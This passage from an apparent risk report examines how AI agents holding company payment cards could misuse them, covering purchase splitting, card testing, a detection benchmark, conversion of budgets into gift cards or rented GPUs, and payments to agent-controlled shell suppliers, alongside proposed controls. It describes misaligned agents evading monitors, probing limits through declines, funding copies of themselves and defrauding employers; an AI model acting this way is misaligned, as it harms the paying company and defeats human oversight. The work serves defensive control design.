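An auditor can look for splitting by adding up purchases that seem to belong together. The US Department of Veterans Affairs spent about $5 billion on purchase cards in fiscal year 2019. Stricter purchasing rules apply above the micropurchase threshold, which was then $10,000, and federal rules forbid the department's employees to split a purchase to stay under it. The department's inspector general searched about 7.2 million card transactions for groups that had the same card, date and merchant and totaled more than $10,000.

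The search flagged 226,433 transactions worth about $564.7 million, or 3.2% of all transactions, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Year 2019 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (2020). A year earlier, the search flagged about 701,000 transactions worth $799 million, or 9.9% of the total.

The inspector general's team didn't examine the individual transactions, so these flags don't prove that purchases were split, let alone that anyone committed fraud. A hospital could easily place several unrelated orders with one medical supplier on the same day, and the search would flag them if they added up to more than $10,000.

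Closer checks have confirmed far fewer cases. After an allegation of split purchases at the VA's St. Louis health system, the inspector general found 25 among 268 purchases, worth about $61,000. In the year to September 2019, the inspector general's investigators closed 23 cases of suspected purchase-card fraud of all kinds and substantiated five. Neither result shows what share of the 226,433 flags were real, because the first comes from a site where splitting had already been reported and the second covers only cases that investigators opened.

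The VA Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (2024) found 12,144 potential splits in the year to June 2023, made up of more than 47,000 transactions worth over $188 million. The inspector general rated the risk as low. The team again didn't check each potential split individually. The two assessments describe their searches differently, so the drop in potential splits may not mean an equal drop in actual splitting.

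The 2019 search would also miss real splits if the buyer paid on different days, used two cards or went to two merchants. Petrone spread her orders over years, so a search for same-day purchases could have found only those she placed on the same day.

The company in the example could run the same kind of search for purchases that total more than $500 on one card, at one seller, in one day. This would catch an agent that placed four $450 orders in an afternoon, but not one that placed an order each week. To catch the slower agent, the company could add up each seller's payments from all ten cards over a month. This would also flag many legitimate suppliers, because a company with ten agents will often pay a supplier more than $500 a month.

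In this case the monthly limit keeps the extra work small. If all ten agents together can spend only $20,000, at most 39 sellers can each receive more than $500, and a person could look at those in an hour or two. The VA's inspector general had hundreds of thousands of flags, which is probably why its team didn't check them.

### Card testing

In card testing, which Visa calls enumeration, criminals make small trial payments to find working details for other people's cards. An approved payment confirms that the account is real, and they can then run up charges on it, according to Finextra's *Visa applies generative AI to clamp down on brute force attacks*. They can also sell the details to other criminals.

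Visa (2024) estimated that card testing caused $1.1 billion a year in fraud losses. In November, Visa (2026) reported that the volume of card testing had risen 35% in a year, based on activity from January to June 2026, and that attackers were using AI agents to test payment controls. But Visa also blocked 200% more of these attempts than in the previous six months, and the related losses fell 21.4% in a year. Losses had already fallen 16% in the second half of 2025, according to Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026). Visa is reporting on its own defences, but a fall in losses despite more attempts suggests that they help.

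Card testing hurts sellers and banks even when no fraud follows. Visa's *Anti-Enumeration and Account Testing Best Practices* (2023) describes higher processing fees, lost stock and wasted work on orders that no real customer placed.

One defence is a risk score that Visa sends with an online payment to help the issuer decide whether to approve it. Visa calculates the score within 20 milliseconds from more than 182 attributes, according to VentureBeat's *How Visa is using generative AI to battle account fraud attacks*. Visa also looks for attacks across its network and warns the affected acquirers and sellers. Before helping to block an attack, it checks how much legitimate business the block would disrupt, according to the spring edition of Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025).

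A single small payment looks harmless, and one seller may receive only a few of the attempts. Visa has an advantage because it can see thousands of them at different sellers. A company with several agents should likewise check their combined spending as well as each card. If ten agents each pay the same seller $90, no card has an unusual charge, but the seller has received $900.

An authorized agent can learn its card's restrictions from declines, much as card testers learn which numbers work. If the issuer declines a $600 purchase and approves one for $490, a limit probably lies between the two. A decline at one seller and an approval at another for the same amount suggests a category lock. Declined purchases don't use up any of the agent's budget. If the agent can read the company's authorization records, it may not have to guess, since Stripe records the reason for each decline.

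The company can treat repeated declines as a warning sign. It should probably tell its agents their limits, because they need this information to plan their work. An agent that knows its limit has little innocent reason to keep trying to exceed it. The company could freeze a card after, say, three spending-control declines in a day and have someone review the attempts. One decline is weak evidence of a problem, because sales tax can push a $490 purchase over a $500 limit.

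Slow misuse is harder to notice. According to the fall 2025 edition of Visa's *Biannual Threats Report*, criminals avoid detection by moving slowly while they collect card details, then spend quickly before fraud controls react. In data from two criminal marketplaces, Visa linked 85% to 93% of the exposed accounts to card testing at least 12 months earlier.

Velocity limits work best against the fast stage and do little to stop the slow one. If each of the example's ten agents made one unwanted $100 purchase a week, the company would lose $52,000 a year, about a fifth of the $240,000 maximum.

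### How often does monitoring software notice?

Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, tested how well software detects improper payments by AI agents. They generated artificial payment records from statistics on 1,647 paid online services and 1,068 real payments, then added 20 kinds of fraud or misuse. Each test case was a session, a series of actions by one agent. They set the software's alarm thresholds using only clean records, aiming to flag at most 10% of legitimate sessions. In the test, it flagged 6.5%.

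| What happens in the session | Share of sessions flagged |
| --- | --- |
| The agent pays more than its limit | 90% |
| The agent raises its payments step by step | 89% |
| The agent splits payments to stay under a limit | 53% |
| The agent makes too many payments too quickly | 11% |
| The agent disguises the service it pays for | 6% |
| The agent rotates payments among different recipients | 0% |
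| Nothing improper | 6.5% |

The software caught about half of the splitting. It did no better than chance on disguised services and rotating recipients. With only about 30 sessions of each kind, the margin of error is 19 percentage points either way, so the true rate for splitting could be anywhere from about a third to almost three quarters.

Both researchers work at Gordon AI, which released the detection software used in the test and has a commercial interest in showing that agent payments need such tools. Still, a company that wanted only to advertise its software would be unlikely to publish a result of zero, and the researchers describe their main finding as negative.

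The 90% figure measures how well software recognizes a payment as excessive when each agent's limit is a multiple of its usual spending. It doesn't mean that a card limit fails one time in ten, because a card issuer declines any purchase above a fixed amount. The low figures for splitting and rotation don't apply to a monthly limit either. If a $2,000 limit covers all of an agent's purchases, the agent can't exceed it by rotating among 20 sellers. The researchers didn't score detection based on an organization's total spending or the behaviour of related agents, which is the information that would help most against splitting.

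The benchmark's payments also differ greatly from the example's. They settle irreversibly in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. The median payment is $0.007, so a human check, at an assumed $1 per review, costs 143 times as much as the payment. Srivastava and Paul conclude that at this scale a person can review an agent only after enough evidence has built up, and can't review each payment.

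A company that makes $500 purchases doesn't have this problem. If a review took an employee five minutes and cost $5, checking all 40 purchases in the example would cost $200 a month, or 1% of the $20,000 budget. Checking 200 purchases of $100 would cost $1,000, or 5%. The company can also catch more misuse by accepting more false alarms. When the researchers let the software flag up to 20% of clean sessions instead of 10%, it detected 69% of the attacks it could observe, up from 44%.

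Another approach is to read what the agent writes while it plans a purchase. In one test, two tools scored a sentence in which an agent planned to split a payment into three to stay under a limit. A scanner for jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules) gave it 0 out of 1, while a language model acting as a judge gave it 0.95. The judge caught 53% of all sessions in which agents planned to evade a rule, but it also flagged 13.3% of legitimate reasoning. This method depends on the agent writing down its plan, which a misaligned agent might learn not to do.

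The attacks in the benchmark don't adapt to the software either. An agent that noticed which purchases led to questions could change its behaviour, so detection rates for a capable misaligned agent may well be lower.

### Paying twice for the same thing

An agent can also repeat a payment by mistake. For example, an agent pays $400 for a subscription, the seller's page fails to load, and the agent pays again. Both charges are under $500 and together they fit within the monthly limit, so the card's controls allow them. The company's maximum loss doesn't change, but it has paid $800 for a $400 subscription.

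Automated buyers may often pay twice when they retry a failed payment. In the benchmark, 20.3% of payments fail at first and agents retry 70% of those. Only 35% of the retries reuse the original idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving system recognize a repeated request. The other 65% pay twice. These rates imply about nine double payments for every 100 attempts. The failure rate comes from one stablecoin payment system, so it may be quite different for cards.

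Without such an identifier, a double payment looks the same as two separate purchases of one product. In fiscal year 2019, the VA's inspector general flagged about 1.8 million card transactions, a quarter of the department's total, as potential duplicates worth $405.7 million. They matched on date, merchant, card and amount, but most were presumably legitimate repeat purchases. The benchmark's software had an identifier for each intended purchase and flagged 99% of the sessions with accidental losses.

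However, the software couldn't distinguish accidental double payments from deliberate ones. A misaligned agent trying to send a seller extra money could pay twice and blame a failed page. For the company's accounts, recovering the money matters more than the reason, but an agent that repeatedly pays the same seller twice deserves a closer look.

The company in the example can prevent most double payments by giving every purchase an order number and having its approval server decline a second payment for the same order. The agent must not be able to create order numbers, or it could use a new one to pay for the same purchase twice. A single-use card for each order also blocks a second payment. If the issuer approved the first payment but the seller never completed the order, the agent has to ask for another card, and someone can check what happened to the first $400 before issuing the new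 card.

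## Can permitted purchases be turned into money or computing power?

If a misaligned agent spends its $2,000 budget on software licences that nobody needs, the company loses $2,000, but the agent may gain nothing. It gains only if the purchase serves its own aims or can be exchanged for something that does. The fungible value of a purchase is how much the agent can get by exchanging it for money or for something it can use almost as freely. A $500 graphics card that the agent can sell for $350 has a fungible value of $350, or 70% of its price.

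Exposure measures the company's loss, so it doesn't depend on what the agent gets in return. Fungible value matters more to a company worried about what an agent could do with the proceeds, such as paying people to help it or running copies of itself on outside computers.

### Gift cards

In *The secondary market in gift cards*, McKenzie calls gift cards "a form of privately issued money". He compares them to the notes that American banks once issued, which traded at a discount to face value that depended on the bank's reputation.

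Retailers' gift cards also trade at a discount. In one snapshot from Think Insights, a resale platform bought a clothing retailer's cards at 21% below face value and sold them at 10% below. At that purchase price, an agent could turn $2,000 of gift cards into $1,580. Ten agents, each with a virtual card limited to $2,000 a month, could turn their combined $240,000 a year into $189,600.

The discount varies by retailer and may have changed since that snapshot. The American Economic Association describes a 2007 study in which the economist Jennifer Pate compared the final prices of gift cards on eBay with their face value and ranked the best and worst. An agent would presumably choose cards that hold their value well, so it might recover more than 79% of what it spends on them.

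An agent that sold directly to a shopper at 10% below face value would keep $1,800. But the shopper would have to trust a stranger whose card might be empty, and the platform's margin probably pays in part for taking that risk. At the example's scale, the agents should easily find buyers through a platform. One resale site sold cards with a face value of $16.47 million in November 2025, according to BriefGlance's *Black Friday's Unsung Hero*. The ten agents' $20,000 would be about 0.1% of that.

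An agent wouldn't need to resell Visa and Mastercard gift cards, because most sellers accept them. In 2014, a card worth $250 to $500 carried a purchase fee of $4.95, according to Fortune's *how to make the most out of gifting gift cards* (2014). At that rate, an agent could make four purchases of $500 each, including fees, and hold about $1,980 in gift cards, or 99% of what it spent. Fees were higher relative to the value of smaller cards. A $20 card had a $2.95 fee, so $2,000 would have bought only $1,740 in gift cards.

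Buying gift cards would remove most of the company's controls. The agent would exchange money it can spend only at software and cloud sellers for money it can spend almost anywhere, and it could still use the gift cards after the company froze its virtual card. It would first have to find a seller in a permitted category that stocks them.

### Goods, store credit and prepaid balances

Physical goods usually lose more value on resale than gift cards do, though the loss depends on the product, its condition and how scarce it is. If an agent bought four $500 graphics cards from a permitted software store and resold them at 30% below the purchase price, it would get $1,400, less postage and any marketplace fee. The Yale employee's scheme worked this way for years at a large scale, but an outside business resold the equipment for her.

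Refunds normally go back to the card used for the purchase, returning the money to the company. Some sellers offer store credit instead, and then the agent could still have the full $2,000 to spend, though only at that store. The card's limits don't apply when the agent spends the credit, because no authorization request goes to the issuer. The company's records would still show the original purchase, so a reviewer might see a receipt for accounting software and no sign that the agent returned it and spent the credit on something else.

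A prepaid service balance is money that a customer deposits with a seller and spends over time. Cloud companies and AI providers commonly sell their services this way. The deposit keeps its full value within the service, and a $500 top-up looks like a normal part of a software agent's work. If the balance is in the company's account, an employee can see it and stop the agent from using it. But an agent that opened a separate account could keep using the balance after losing its virtual card.

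| Route | What remains from $2,000 | What the agent needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visa or Mastercard gift cards, at 2014 fees | $1,980 | A permitted seller that stocks them |
| Retailers' gift cards, resold at a 21% discount | $1,580 | A resale account and a way to receive money |
| Goods, resold at an assumed 30% discount | $1,400, less postage and fees | A delivery address, a buyer and a way to receive money |
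| Store credit | Up to $2,000, at one store | A seller that refunds in credit |
| Prepaid balance | Up to $2,000, at one service | An account the agent controls |
| Computing | $2,000 of computing | An account with a provider that has free capacity |

### An agent without a bank account

Most of these routes involve steps that are easy for a person but hard for a program. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study an agent that can pay for its own operation without a human sponsor. They point out that agents have significant difficulty using traditional banks because they have no legal identity. Even an agent with money, they argue, remains tied to a particular host or to an account that requires an identity check, and closing that account can stop it.

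An agent inside a company can use the company's office address and its accounts that have already passed identity checks. However, employees see parcels sent to the office, and a marketplace would normally pay the proceeds of a sale into the company's own bank account. To keep the money, the agent needs a payout method that it controls.

Cryptocurrency can remove the need for a bank, since anyone who holds a wallet's secret key can spend from it. Qu and colleagues note that some computing and AI services already accept it, and that agents can hire people online for physical tasks. An agent with no delivery address could use such a helper to receive goods. But the helper would want to be paid and might report the arrangement. If a helper kept 20% of the $1,400 from the graphics cards, the agent would have $1,120 left.

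These frictions are part of the bound, but they don't reduce every month's proceeds equally. An agent gets nothing if it can't open a resale account, but once it has one, it can use it for every later sale. A company would therefore be unwise to assume that a 50% chance of failing an identity check halves its risk each month. The check is most useful if the provider repeats it or asks for new evidence when the account's activity changes.

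Qu and colleagues consider the objection that cloud providers and governments could prevent self-funding agents altogether. They reply that an agent could spread across several providers and countries, so central control would make such agents rarer without ruling them out. That is a reasonable answer for the world as a whole, but making conversion rarer would still help the company in the example, because each of its ten agents would have to find a provider with weak checks.

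### Computing needs no conversion

An agent that wants computing power doesn't need to buy gift cards or resell goods. The cards in the example are meant for cloud services, so the agent is permitted to rent a computer and can spend the full $2,000 on it. It doesn't need a delivery address or have to receive any money.

Cloud companies rent out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, by the hour. Some agents come with instructions for renting them. Nous Research's Hermes agent, for example, reads a guide called *Lambda Labs GPU Cloud* when a task calls for GPUs from the cloud company Lambda. The guide covers single machines and clusters of 16 to 512 GPUs.

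The Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, is a common reference for prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. These figures come from different samples and periods, so the gap doesn't measure a typical discount. Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, gives a list price of $2.73 at the provider Massed Compute, which suggests that a small customer can pay about as little as the index price. Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* lists $3.99 for an H100 and $6.69 for the newer B200 for customers who rent without going through its sales team.

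Older consumer chips are far cheaper to rent. On 3 December 2026, Unit Price Index's *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index* listed an RTX 3090 at $0.22 an hour. That chip has less than a third of the H100's memory.

| GPU and hourly price | Hours for $2,000 | Hours for $20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100, completed rentals, $2.74 | 730 | 7,299 |
| H100, median advertised price, $3.53 | 567 | 5,666 |
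| H100, Lambda, $3.99 | 501 | 5,013 |
| B200, Lambda, $6.69 | 299 | 2,990 |
| RTX 3090, $0.22 | 9,091 | 90,909 |

An average month has 730 hours, so at the price of completed rentals, each agent's budget would cover renting one H100 continuously. Together, the ten agents could rent ten.

Mills reports a speed of about 1,885 tokens (pieces of words) a second for Kolibri, a model that writes text. At that speed, one H100 would produce almost 5 billion tokens in 730 hours.

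Larger models need several GPUs at once. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 13 of them, and a practical setup might use 16. One agent's $2,000 would run 16 H100s for just under two days, and the ten agents' $20,000 would run them for 19 days. Training a frontier model takes millions of GPU-hours, far more than the roughly 88,000 that $240,000 buys at $2.74 per GPU-hour.

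The more immediate concern is an agent that pays for copies of itself. Qu and colleagues cite a reported operating cost of about $1 an hour for agents running on one efficient model, MiniMax M2.5, under certain configurations. At that cost, $2,000 a month would keep two copies running continuously, and $20,000 would keep 27 running. Qu and colleagues count an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue at least covers its costs for model use, tools, cloud services, transactions and failed attempts. They find little evidence that agents can earn that much reliably over long periods. An agent with a company card can keep running without earning its own revenue for as long as the company keeps paying.

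The monthly limit doesn't cap how much computing an agent uses at one time. If an agent deposited $2,000 a month in a prepaid account for three months, the $6,000 would buy about 2,190 H100-hours at $2.74 each. The agent could use them all in one day by running 91 GPUs at once, if the seller had that many free and allowed a new customer to rent them.

### Availability and changing prices

Shortages sometimes limit purchases of computing power. In September, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reported that "GPU supply has gone to zero." But by late November, sellers had unsold servers and rental rates were falling, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. A company can't rely on a shortage to stop an agent from buying computing power, because the market can change within weeks.

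A dollar budget also buys more computing power when prices fall. In December, the same price index that listed the RTX 3090 had an H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory, at $0.50 an hour, 86% below the median. At that price, $2,000 buys 4,000 hours, compared with 730 on an H100 at $2.74. Such offers may be brief, and a single listing doesn't show that many machines are available. Prices could also rise. Akash Network, which sells cloud computing, expects rental prices for newer GPUs to increase by roughly 10% to 20% in 2027. A company that wants to limit computing power should therefore set a limit in GPU-hours as well as dollars.

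Large reserved clusters are harder to buy with the example's cards. Lambda charges $6.16 per GPU-hour for 16 H100s reserved for at least two weeks, so the shortest reservation costs about $33,000. That is more than all ten agents can spend in a month, and the customer has to talk to Lambda's sales team first. An agent can avoid both obstacles by renting single machines, but these are less suited to work that needs many GPUs to exchange data quickly.

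A public price for computing may also help buyers and sellers agree on what an hour is worth. In August, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) reported that CME, a futures exchange, planned to introduce contracts based on H100 and B200 GPU rental prices. These contracts wouldn't by themselves let an agent sell the hours it had rented, so computing is still more useful to an agent that wants to run software than to one that wants cash.

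### Controls on conversion

Blocking quasi-cash categories can miss gift cards that a software store sells as a sideline, and it does not stop an agent from buying computing power from a permitted cloud seller.

Some sellers limit each customer's gift-card purchases. This protects the company in the example only if the seller's limit is tighter than the virtual card's. A limit of $500 a day would let an agent spend its whole $2,000 on gift cards in four days. A limit of $100 a month would cut the most it could spend on gift cards at that seller by 95%, but the agent could go to another seller.

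An activation delay prevents a gift card from being used until some time after purchase. If the delay is 24 hours and someone checks the agents' purchases every morning, the company has a chance to cancel before the agent can use or sell the card. With monthly reviews, the same delay achieves almost nothing. There seems to be little public evidence on how much money these delays save, so a company shouldn't reduce its estimate of the maximum loss because of them.

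Receipt matching, in which a reviewer compares each charge with an itemized receipt, works best when the problem appears on the receipt. A $500 gift card on a software store's invoice should be easy to spot. But in the federal audit of government purchase cards, inspectors at the housing department found inadequate documents for 47% of the purchases they questioned. Receipts help even less with store credit, which the agent obtains after the purchase, or with a cloud top-up that looks like every other top-up.

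For prepaid balances and computing, the company needs to check who controls the account and what runs on it. It could require agents to buy cloud services only through accounts that an employee owns, and decline top-ups to other accounts when its approval server can identify them. The employee could then cap the number of GPUs and compare the hours used with each agent's tasks. Qu and colleagues similarly recommend watching for unusual patterns when software sets up computing resources automatically, and requiring a human check in sensitive cases.

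A stricter option is to block cloud sellers on the agents' cards and have employees buy computing for them. The agents could no longer turn their card budgets directly into GPU-hours. But many cloud accounts bill after use, so the company would also need a hard cap on the account.

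## Can an agent pay a supplier it controls?

An agent that controls a supplier doesn't need to resell what it buys, because the company pays the supplier directly. Fraud examiners call the human version a billing scheme. An insider submits invoices for goods that don't exist, for real goods at inflated prices, or for personal purchases, and the employer pays. The supplier may be a shell company that exists only on paper, or a real business in which the insider has a hidden interest.

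Suppose one of the example's agents controls a supplier that says it sells data software. Each month the agent buys four $500 subscriptions from it. Every purchase is within the $500 limit, the total is within the $2,000 limit, the seller has a permitted category code, and each charge has an invoice. The card's controls approve these purchases just as they would approve four subscriptions that somebody needs.

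### How long billing schemes last

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years about fraud people commit against their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Billing schemes appeared in 508 of them (21%) and were more common at organizations with fewer than 100 employees (28%) than at larger ones (18%). The median loss was $90,000 and the median scheme ran for 14 months before detection, which is about $6,400 a month.

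That monthly figure is more than three times one agent's limit in the example, but less than a third of the combined limit for all ten. Over 14 months, one agent could pay its own supplier $28,000, and ten agents could pay $280,000. If the 14 months began partway through a calendar month, the ten agents could draw on 15 monthly limits and pay $300,000.

Half of the billing schemes lasted longer than 14 months. Across all types of fraud, detection took half as long at organizations that ran surprise audits.

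| Cases | Median months before detection | One agent | Ten agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All frauds, with surprise audits | 8 | $16,000 | $160,000 |
| Billing schemes | 14 | $28,000 | $280,000 |
| All frauds, without surprise audits | 16 | $32,000 | $320,000 |

The difference doesn't prove that surprise audits halve the time, since organizations that run them probably have other good controls too.

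The survey covers only detected frauds. Each examiner described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Choosing the largest cases probably raises the median loss, and perhaps the duration, because longer frauds tend to cost more. Leaving out undetected frauds probably lowers the duration. It's hard to tell which effect on duration is larger.

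Tips exposed 43% of all the frauds in the survey, followed by internal audit (15%) and management review (13%). ACFE doesn't break these figures down for billing schemes. More than half of the tips came from employees, who may have noticed a colleague acting oddly or suddenly becoming rich. The most common warning sign was a perpetrator living beyond their means, which occurred in 39% of cases. An agent has no lifestyle to raise suspicion, and fewer people may be in a position to notice its behaviour. But its actions can leave detailed logs, which are much easier for a reviewer to search than an employee's memory. The 14-month figure is therefore only a rough guide for agents.

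### Two prosecuted schemes

Paul Welch's case closely resembles that of an agent with a company card. Welch was the IT manager of Algas-SDI, an energy manufacturing company in Washington State. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California man pleads guilty to wire fraud for $1 million fraud scheme*, he opened payment-processor accounts under a name very similar to a real computer-services company's. He then charged Algas-SDI's credit cards for equipment and services that the real company never provided. Between January 2021 and January 2024, he moved about $879,175 into his own accounts through at least 250 of these charges.

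Algas-SDI employees asked Welch for invoices several times, and he emailed fake ones. In 2023, someone in accounting found personal purchases on his card. He said they were accidental and promised to repay them, but never did. He kept charging for the fake supplier until the company confronted and fired him in January 2024. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison in February 2026, according to Kent Reporter's *Man who stole from Kent company receives 18-month sentence* (2026).

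The invoice check failed because all the evidence came from Welch. The real computer-services company had no relationship with him, so calling it on a number he hadn't supplied would probably have exposed the scheme. A $2,000 monthly card limit would also have limited what he could take through the fake supplier to $74,000 over those 37 calendar months, about 8% of the actual amount.

Amazon lost far more in much less time. Kayricka Wortham, an operations manager at a warehouse in Georgia, could approve both new vendors and their invoices. She gave fake vendor details to subordinates, who entered them into Amazon's system without knowing they were false, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Mastermind of $10 million Amazon fraud scheme sentenced to 16 years*. She then approved the vendors and their invoices, and Amazon paid about $9.4 million. The department's *Jury convicts owner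 of Amazon delivery business for fraud schemes* dates the fraud to roughly January to June 2022, so the scheme took about $1.6 million a month.

Wortham made both decisions that mattered, and her subordinates only typed in the details of each new vendor, though having two people involved might have looked like separation of duties. Another conspirator at Amazon also approved fake vendors, so splitting Wortham's two powers between them wouldn't have stopped the fraud.

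### What an agent would need to get paid

To receive card payments from the company, an agent's supplier would need several things that are easy for software to request but not always easy for it to obtain:

1. **A company and a tax number.** In May 2026, Arvanaghi (2026), in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, announced that an agent could form a company in any US state through Meow. A tax number still requires a person. Guidance for IRS staff says that a mailed or faxed application must name an individual, not another company, as the responsible party, unless the applicant is a government body. A foreign individual doesn't necessarily need a US taxpayer number.
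2. **A bank account.** Meow's agents can apply for one and operate it within limits that the user sets. The legal account holder is still a person or a verified company, according to Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts*.
3. **A merchant account.** For a US company, Stripe may ask for the business's name, address and tax number, the name and date of birth of the person opening the account, and details of the owners. Typed-in details are sometimes enough, but Stripe's *Identity verification for connected accounts* says it may also ask for a government ID or proof of address.
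4. **Something to show the buyer.** An agent can write a website, a product description and an invoice without help.

At least one agent appears to have completed much of this list. Unchained reports that Manfred, an agent from the company ClawBank, formed a US company, obtained a tax number and held an insured bank account. Given the IRS rule, a person was presumably responsible for the tax number application. Meow and ClawBank both benefit from making their agents sound independent, but their accounts still suggest that software can now do most of the paperwork.

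The main remaining obstacle is that the agent needs a person's identity. A misaligned agent could look for a human partner or misuse somebody's details. In the Amazon case, a human-resources assistant and a loss-prevention employee supplied names and Social Security numbers that Wortham used for more fake vendor accounts. A company should therefore not give agents that can spend money access to its personnel records.

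After a seller opens an account, Stripe can ask for more information once a certain time has passed or charges reach a certain volume. It pauses charges or payouts if the seller doesn't provide the information. A supplier that received $20,000 a month from ten agents might reach a volume threshold sooner than one that received $2,000 a month from a single agent.

A company that gives an agent a business to run removes most of these obstacles itself. Arvanaghi suggests that each agent could have its own company, bank account and card. Suppose the company in the example set this up for one agent, and the other nine used their cards to buy services from the new business. The money would still belong to the group, but the agent could save $18,000 a month in a bank account outside the original cards' limits. Only the new account's controls would restrict how the agent spent it.

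Once the supplier exists, an agent can use it to turn its budget into money with little loss. The Justice Department estimates that Welch gained about $950,000 from all his schemes and that the company lost about $982,520, with transaction fees accounting for the difference. At that ratio, an agent would keep about $1,930 of its $2,000, compared with $1,580 from retailers' gift cards resold at a 21% discount. It could also repeat this every month without finding a new buyer.

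### When the supplier is real

An agent can favour a supplier without owning it. The agent's developer might run the supplier, or another agent might, perhaps one built on the same model. If the supplier delivers a real product at a somewhat inflated price, a check for fake invoices won't catch the favouritism.

ACFE classes hidden conflicts of interest in purchasing as corruption, which it counts separately from billing schemes. When the main perpetrator worked in a purchasing department, 83% of cases involved corruption and 30% involved billing schemes. That pattern is relevant to agents that choose suppliers, though their motives may differ from those of employees. An employee usually wants a bribe or a share of the profits. A misaligned agent might want another copy of its model to have money, and an agent with no such aim might have learned to recommend its developer's products.

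Agents have already traded with each other. Unchained reports that ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, told two of the company's agents to find another legal entity and buy or sell something, and that they agreed on a contract for a logo. ClawBank set up the trade as a demonstration, and nothing about it was improper. But a company whose purchasing agent bought a logo this way would have trouble judging whether the agent had looked for a better offer.

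Suppose the ten agents in the example spend their full budgets with related suppliers that charge 25% more than their rivals. The company would overpay by $4,000 a month, or $56,000 over 14 months. That is a fifth of the loss from fictitious suppliers, but the overcharging may well last longer because the software works, so nobody has a reason to complain.

A proposed new type of company could make some of these suppliers easier to recognize. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, describe an "artificial intelligence company" that an AI agent would manage from day to day. It would have one owner, either a person or another entity, and would have to keep enough capital and a log of its activities. It would also have to tell customers that it was a temporary test entity. A buyer would then know that an AI ran the supplier,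 but the disclosures they list don't include any connection to the buyer's own agent.

To detect favouritism, the company needs to know which offers the agent rejected. It could require at least two quotes for any recurring purchase and have someone other than the agent request one of them, since an agent can choose weak competitors to make its preferred supplier look good. It could also ask the agent's developer to disclose which suppliers the developer owns or has commercial agreements with, as an employee would normally have to do.

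### Controls on suppliers

ACFE compares losses at organizations with and without 18 anti-fraud controls, but the 18 don't include approved-vendor lists or invoice matching. Prosecuted cases show how such controls fail, but we can't tell from them how often the controls succeed.

An approved-vendor list would stop most newly invented suppliers, provided the agent can't add to it. The list is weaker if it identifies suppliers only by name. Welch used a name close to a real company's, and the U.S. Department of Justice describes an office manager at a California construction company who disguised more than $700,000 in transfers as payments to vendors, partly by creating fake profiles in the names of real companies. The list should therefore record where the money goes, using the supplier's account number for bank transfers and its merchant ID for card payments. The company should confirm the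 merchant ID with the supplier directly.

Before paying an invoice, accountants often compare it with the order and the delivery record, a check called three-way matching. It works only if the three documents come from different people. Marsha Jester, who managed supplies at client sites for a New Jersey company, took $489,489.54 from five businesses over seven years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Jersey Woman Sentenced to Federal Prison for Defrauding an Evansville Business*. Her role included ordering products and approving invoices. She submitted 119 fake invoices and entered fake inventory, so the records showed deliveries that never happened.

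An agent that places an order, confirms that the software works and files the invoice would control all three records of the purchase. Software isn't physically delivered, so the company needs other evidence that it received the product. It could ask the employee who needed the product to sign in to it, or check how many people used it that month. If no employee has ever opened a subscription, the company should look into it even when the paperwork is in order.

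Separating vendor set-up from payment would have limited Wortham's power at Amazon, but it fails when the people doing the two jobs collude. In another case, a chief executive approved 21 fraudulent contracts and invoices from a shell company that his accomplice had created. The scheme sent that company nearly $2 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A company faces a similar risk if one agent proposes suppliers and another pays them, and both run on the same misaligned model, so a person should approve new suppliers.

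Cards make this separation easy to overlook. A company that pays by bank transfer usually has to enter a supplier's details before the first payment, and it can check the supplier then. An agent card works at any seller that accepts cards and passes the category lock, so there may be no set-up step. The company can add one by having its approval server decline payments to a seller until an employee has checked it.

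That check should use information the agent didn't supply. An employee could look up when the supplier was registered and who owns it, call it on a number from an independent source, and ask who its other customers are. At 15 minutes each, checking ten new suppliers a month would take two and a half hours. A real company with a human partner might still pass, but the agent would need to find that partner first.

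A scheme can continue after a company finds one fake supplier. A marketing director in Maryland billed his employer through shell companies whose ownership he hid, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. When an associate returned virtually all of the money stolen up to then, the director gave his employer a plausible explanation and continued with a different shell company and associate. After finding one suspicious supplier, the company in the example should review every seller that the same agent has used. It should also search all ten agents' records, since software that looks for odd payments does badly when agents rotate payments among recipients.

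Declining every unfamiliar seller would keep an agent that looks for new software from doing its job. The company could instead let each agent spend up to $100 a month at sellers that nobody has checked, enough for many trials and small tools. If the checks on approved sellers worked, ten agents could pay fictitious suppliers at most $1,000 a month, or $14,000 over 14 months instead of $280,000.

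## Do human approvals catch what card limits miss?

Card limits can't show whether the company wants a purchase, but a person reviewing the purchase might know. A company can have someone approve every purchase, approve only those above a set amount, or review the charges afterwards. These checks work only if the reviewer has the right information and pays attention.

### Approving every purchase

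In April 2026, Stripe launched a version of Link, its digital wallet for consumers, for AI agents. The agent sends a spend request, the user approves it, and Link gives the agent a single-use card for that purchase. Hill wrote in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that every request needed the user's review at launch, but that Stripe planned to let users set spending limits and choose when an agent could act without asking. Konrad reported in *Data* (2026) that Link served about 200 agents by October.

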